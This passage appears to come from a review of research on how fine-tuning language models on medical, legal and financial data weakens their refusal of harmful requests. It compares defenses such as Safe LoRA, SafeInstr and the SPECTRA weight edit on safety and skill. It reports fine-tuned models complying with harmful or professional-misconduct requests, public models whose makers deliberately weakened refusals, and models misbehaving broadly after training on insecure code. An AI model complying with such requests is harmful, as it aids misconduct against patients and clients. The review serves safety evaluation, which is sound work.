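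*SafeMERGE* (2025) tests SafeInstr, which it calls SafeInstruct, on GSM8K math problems and on PubMedQA, a medical task in which a model reads a research abstract and answers yes, no or maybe. With 100 safety examples added to the fine-tuning data, Llama-2-7B-Chat had a harmful score (lower is safer) of 10.2 after training on GSM8K and 26.0 after training on PubMedQA. With 2,500 safety examples, the scores were 7.5 and 12.2. The medical task therefore needed 25 times as many safety examples to reach roughly the score that math reached with 100. That gap depended on the model. With 100 safety examples, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had almost equal scores after math and medical training (17.8 and 18.9), and Qwen-2-7B-Instruct was safer after the medical task (15.5) than after math (19.5). Extra safety examples didn't noticeably reduce accuracy on either task.

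Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues provide a test of usefulness in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*. They compared Safe LoRA with ordinary LoRA fine-tuning, choosing the most accurate settings for each. Two of their tasks need only a short answer: true or false for BoolQ's reading questions, and a letter for ARC's school science questions. A third, Science10k, has harder science questions, such as one on anomalies in quantum field theory, and its training answers explain the reasoning before giving a letter. Their accuracy figures give these retained gains for Safe LoRA:

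| Model | BoolQ | ARC | GSM8K | Science10k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 98% | 98% | 88% | 73% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99% | 100% | 97% | 84% |
| Qwen-3-4B | 96% | 88% | 142% | 103% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 91% | 117% | 115% | 97% |

With Safe LoRA, the Llama models kept nearly all of their fine-tuning gain on short answers but lost between a sixth and a quarter of their gain on specialist science. Testing only on BoolQ would not have shown that loss. The Qwen models did not show this pattern, and they learned math better with Safe LoRA than without it.

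This evidence only makes it plausible that Vaccine, Lisa, Booster or RepNoise could look harmless on labeling tasks and still interfere with specialist reasoning, at least on some models. A provider can't use it to estimate how large the loss would be. SOT, SafeInstr and Safe LoRA work very differently, so any difficulty that Vaccine, Booster or RepNoise causes in learning contract law would have a different source.

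### What harmless professional data does to safety

Paramkusham (2026), in *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models*, fine-tuned three small models on data from all three fields. The medical data combined licensing-exam questions with PubMedQA. The legal tasks were picking the correct holding of a court case and finding clauses in contracts, and the financial data combined general questions with financial news sentences labeled by sentiment. Paramkusham used both clean data and data with misleading statements added, with four training strategies and three random seeds, for a total of 216 runs.

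To measure safety, Paramkusham put 200 harmful requests from the HarmBench collection to each model and counted every answer without a refusal phrase as a successful attack. TinyLlama refused none of them even before fine-tuning, so it couldn't get worse. The other two models had safety training to lose. These are their attack success rates with plain fine-tuning on clean data:

| Model | Before | After medicine | After law | After finance |
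|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | 1.5% | 11.8% | 2.2% | 4.3% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 8.5% | 13.3% | 10.2% | 11.2% |

The rate rose by an average of 3.3 points across clean and misleading data. The largest increase, 10.3 points, came from training Gemma on clean medical data. Training on legal data did little damage to either model. An average over the three fields would therefore understate the risk to a provider with many hospital customers.

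One of the defenses Paramkusham tested, safety replay, mixes conversations from a general preference dataset into the customer's data, much as SafeInstr adds safety examples. It raised the attack success rate by another 9.6 points on average, and by 44.7 points for Gemma on clean medical data. On financial data, three Gemma runs that differed only in their random seed had attack success rates of 2.0%, 15.0% and 69.5%.

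The choice of safety data probably explains much of this failure. Most of the preferred answers in that dataset are helpful replies rather than refusals, and training Gemma on those answers alone raised its attack success rate from 1.5% to 24.5%. The replay runs on law and finance also used over four times as much professional data as plain fine-tuning. The result therefore isn't evidence against Lisa, whose safety phases train on refusals, but a provider can't assume that a dataset will protect a model because its name includes "harmless".

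The other two strategies did less. One trained models to prefer better answers over worse ones, but it had no effect on safety because its training loss stayed at about ln 2, the value for a model that doesn't distinguish between the two. The other added separately trained safety weights to the professional ones. It barely changed the attack success rate, but Gemma lost another 3.8 points on TruthfulQA, a test of questions that often draw false answers. Plain fine-tuning on medicine or finance had already lowered that score by 5.6 to 6.9 points.

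An earlier version of Paramkusham's paper reported that Llama 3.2 1B's attack success rate rose to 70.2% after legal training. The program that detected refusals looked for phrases such as "I can't" with a straight apostrophe, but the fine-tuned model often used a curly one, so some refusals were counted as successful attacks. After Paramkusham corrected this, the rate fell to 10.2%.

Chance can also change the results. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues tested 150 saved versions of two small models, varying the training data, the number of passes over it and the random seed. After four passes over Dolly's general questions and answers, Llama-3.2-1B complied with 73% or 82% of harmful requests, depending on the seed. Many published differences between defenses are smaller than this nine-point gap and often come from a single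 run.

To find out why harmless data weakens safety, Fraser and colleagues kept the questions in Dolly and Alpaca but replaced the answers with ones the model had written itself. Fine-tuning then did far less damage, so they attribute most of the harm to what is new in the answers rather than to fine-tuning itself. If so, a firm's confidential memos might be riskier than film reviews, because much of the memos' content and style would be unfamiliar to the model. Paramkusham's legal data was presumably unfamiliar too, yet it did little harm, so novelty can't be the whole explanation.

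Results are equally mixed for models that other organizations have fine-tuned for medicine. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found no significant overall safety benefit from medical fine-tuning. UltraMedical was safer than its base model, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe were less safe than theirs. *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) compared Qwen3-8B with a version that differed only in its medical fine-tuning. The medical version did worse on every safety measure, including handling of contradictions and demographic bias.

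#### What public fine-tunes lose besides safety

*Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) audited publicly shared fine-tuned models and compared each with a related instruction-trained model on 15 benchmarks. Most were for coding, tool use, cybersecurity or similar work, and none were for medicine, law or finance. The makers of some models had deliberately weakened refusals.

General ability, measured by MMLU and a set of hard reasoning problems, fell by an average of 9.5 points in the Llama group and 9.2 in the Qwen group. Resistance to harmful requests fell by 4.9 points in the Llama group and improved slightly in the Qwen group. The Llama averages include a base model that never had instruction training. Without it, the declines are 9.0 and 3.1 points, respectively. The Qwen group's scores for accepting harmless requests fell by 20 points, a larger drop than its loss of general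 ability.

Han and Takahashi then added a small weight change that pushes a model toward refusing. In the Llama group, it raised the safety score by about 8.5 points but had little effect on general ability, so this kind of patch can restore refusals without recovering lost knowledge.

These losses came from ordinary fine-tuning. Comparing a defended model with one fine-tuned without a defense would not reveal them, because both models could share the loss. The same is true of damage from heavy safety training.

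### Harm that general prompts miss

Most harm tests use requests for help with things that are obviously wrong, such as building a bomb or breaking into a computer, but a request for help with professional misconduct can sound ordinary. For example, a clinic manager might ask for a letter that discourages patients from seeking a second opinion. The request contains no alarming words, so a model that has learned to refuse to help build bombs might still write the letter.

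In *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured general and domain-specific harm in public models that others had fine-tuned for medicine, law and finance. Their general test was 100 requests from AdvBench. For medicine they used MedSafetyBench, whose unsafe requests are based on the American Medical Association's principles of ethics. They found no standard tests for law and finance, so they had Gemini 2.5 Pro draft 2,000 prompts for each field and selected 201 for law and 142 for finance by hand. They also tested a repair called SPECTRA.

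| Model | Field | General prompts, % harmful | Field prompts, % harmful | Field prompts after SPECTRA, % harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Medicine | 0.0 | 28.8 | 11.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | Law | 0.0 | 17.0 | 6.5 |
| Llama 2 7B | Finance | 0.0 | 8.5 | 7.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Medicine | 1.0 | 20.0 | 5.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Finance | 21.0 | 71.8 | 7.0 |

The medical Llama model scored as perfectly safe on the general test, yet it complied with more than a quarter of the unsafe medical requests. This is strong evidence that a safe score on general prompts is not enough to show that a medical model is safe. The evidence that medical training caused the problem is weaker, because the main comparison doesn't include the original chat models, which might have complied with many of the same requests.

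SPECTRA needs no further training. Chhabra and colleagues subtract a model's average internal state on harmless prompts from its average on harmful ones. The difference, r, is the direction in which the model's state moves when it is about to refuse. They take r from the original chat model and use it to change some of the fine-tuned model's weight matrices:

W′ = W + α r rᵀ Π W

Here Π keeps only the part of the output that is most active on harmful prompts, and α sets the strength of the push toward refusal. If h is the matrix's old output for an input, the new output is h + α(rᵀΠh) r. The push therefore grows as the input more closely resembles harmful text, and it should be close to zero for a film review.

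SPECTRA acts after fine-tuning, so it can't slow learning, but it could make the model refuse legitimate work. Chhabra and colleagues tested for this with 1,000 ordinary instructions from Alpaca, and false refusals rose by at most 1.3 points. But a question about lethal doses is more likely to trigger the push than a request for a recipe. The medical exam scores, which didn't change, wouldn't reveal such refusals either.

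General harm tests can also give a broken model a high harm score. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that models trained on ARC or BoolQ sometimes answered harmful questions with a single letter or word. Llama Guard, the moderation model they used, flagged many of these meaningless replies as unsafe. For Qwen-3-4B, the harmful score rose from 27.0 before fine-tuning to 48.7 after ARC. A defense tested on tasks with short answers might therefore appear to prevent harm when it has only kept the model writing sentences. Medical tasks with yes-or-no answers could have the same problem. The Vaccine experiments showed the opposite effect, with one-word answers lowering the harmful score.

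### When the professional data is flawed

A real customer's records may contain bad advice that nobody added on purpose, but the usual experiments treat all of the customer's own data as harmless.

In *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined HealthCareMagic-100k, which holds about 100,000 patients' questions and doctors' replies from an online consultation service. They had GPT-5.6 Sol grade every reply from 1 to 5 for risk to patients, looking for problems that included harmful advice, overconfident diagnoses and misinformation. Only 27.7% of the replies received one of the two safest grades.

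A defense built to resist openly harmful text may do nothing about bad medical, legal or financial advice. Booster and RepNoise learn from examples such as instructions for crimes, which have little in common with an overconfident guess about a rash. Lisa's penalty would resist training on good and bad medical advice equally. A filter for criminal or abusive content would let most of the bad advice through.

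Shi and colleagues changed the data itself, using GPT-5.6 Sol to rewrite 45,000 replies to be safer while keeping them useful. Clinicians reviewed 25,000 of the rewrites. They then trained a selector that learns a weight for each unreviewed example, giving more weight to those that help the model reproduce the reviewed answers. The selector kept the top 80% of a mixed pool of 25,000 examples.

Finally, they fine-tuned on a mixture of this safer data and 50,000 unscreened replies, varying the share of examples from the safer data. They measured skill with HealthBench, in which a model replies to a health conversation and GPT-4 grades the reply against criteria written by physicians. A separate benchmark measured how often the model's answers were safe for patients.

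| Share of safer data | Llama 3.1 8B: skill | Llama 3.1 8B: safe answers, % | Qwen3 8B: skill | Qwen3 8B: safe answers, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19.9 | 38.0 | 33.5 | 69.7 |
| 25% | 20.5 | 42.7 | 33.9 | 71.9 |
| 50% | 21.3 | 55.6 | 34.2 | 78.5 |
| 75% | 20.1 | 64.2 | 33.2 | 82.6 |
| 100% | 19.8 | 74.7 | 33.0 | 86.3 |

The share of safe answers from Llama almost doubled, while its skill score changed by less than two points. This is the most encouraging result here for protecting a professional model without much loss of skill. But the safer data was also medical, so the model trained on medical data whichever mixture it received. A provider that used general refusals as its safety data might see a larger loss of skill. GPT-5.6 Sol also rewrote the replies to fit the five risk categories that the safety benchmark tests, which gave the safer data an advantage on that benchmark.

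Training a model on flawed data in one subject can make it behave badly in others. Fraser and colleagues cite an experiment in which another team trained a model to write insecure code and found that it then misbehaved on unrelated questions. Training on flawed medical or financial advice could plausibly do the same, and a test confined to the customer's field would then also miss some of the harm.

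Fine-tuning on poor data can also reduce skill. *Evaluating Fine-Tuned and Base Language Models in Maternal and Vaccination Healthcare* (2026) found that fine-tuning improved overall performance on maternal health by 4.9% but lowered it on vaccination by 5.2%. Clinicians had curated about a third of the maternal data but contributed nothing to the vaccination data, most of which came from web pages that a language model had expanded. The vaccination set was also only a quarter as large, so data quality may not be the only cause. When fine-tuning reduces skill, a defense that blocks learning might appear to improve the model, as with Lisa on GSM8K.

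### How close the skill tests come to the job

Researchers who work with professional data still measure skill in very different ways, and some don't measure the trained skill at all:

| Study | What counts as skill | How it differs from the job |
|---|---|---|
| Paramkusham | Loss and accuracy in predicting the next token of a reference answer | A wrong drug name may cost no more than an unexpected synonym |
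| Chhabra and colleagues | Medical exam questions, short legal classifications, questions about company filings | Mostly short answers, with little drafting or judgment |
| Shi and colleagues | Written replies to health questions, graded on physicians' criteria | One reply instead of continuing care, and GPT-4 does the grading |
| Han and Takahashi | General knowledge and reasoning | No test of the job each model was trained for |
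| Fraser and colleagues | Not measured | Only safety results |

Loss is the least informative of these measures. Paramkusham's TinyLlama had a lower loss on medical text than Gemma, a model more than twice its size. Paramkusham suggests this is because TinyLlama was trained on more text in a similar format, but the two models also divide text into different tokens, so their losses aren't directly comparable. A lower loss also doesn't show that TinyLlama answers medical questions better. Paramkusham also limited training sequences to 512 tokens, which is too short to fit most contracts.

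A legal or financial test may be as easy to game as SST2, or so hard that it can't show whether a defense did damage. One of Chhabra and colleagues' legal tests asks a model to sort trademarks into five classes, where guessing would score about 20%. The legal Llama model scored 28.4% before SPECTRA and 29.4% after. It had so little skill on this test to begin with that SPECTRA could hardly have reduced it. Part of Paramkusham's financial data is sentiment classification, which is essentially SST2 with sentences about companies instead of films.

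Longer tasks can reveal changes that exam questions miss. Chhabra and colleagues also tested whether models in extended conversations still follow an instruction given several turns earlier. With SPECTRA, the financial Gemma model's score fell from 29% to 13%, while the medical Gemma model's rose from 10% to 24%. Scores for the other models also moved in both directions, so there is no clear evidence of damage. Still, a law firm would care far more about such a change than about a point on a multiple-choice exam.

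Gains from professional fine-tuning can also be small, which makes it hard to detect whether a defense reduces them. In *Domain Fine-Tuning vs. Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2026), Google's Gemma 3 4B answered 46.4% of 1,273 medical licensing questions correctly, and MedGemma 4B, the medical version, answered 53.3%. If a defense removed a quarter of that 6.9-point gain, the score would fall by 1.7 points. On the same questions, MedGemma's score fell by slightly more, 1.9 points, when it was given access to reference texts, and that drop was not statistically significant.

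If a defended and an undefended model's answers differed about as often as MedGemma's did with and without the reference texts, a test would need roughly 6,000 questions to have a good chance of detecting the loss. On SST2, losing a quarter of Llama2-7B's gain in the Vaccine experiments would be a drop of 19 points, which a few hundred film reviews are enough to detect.
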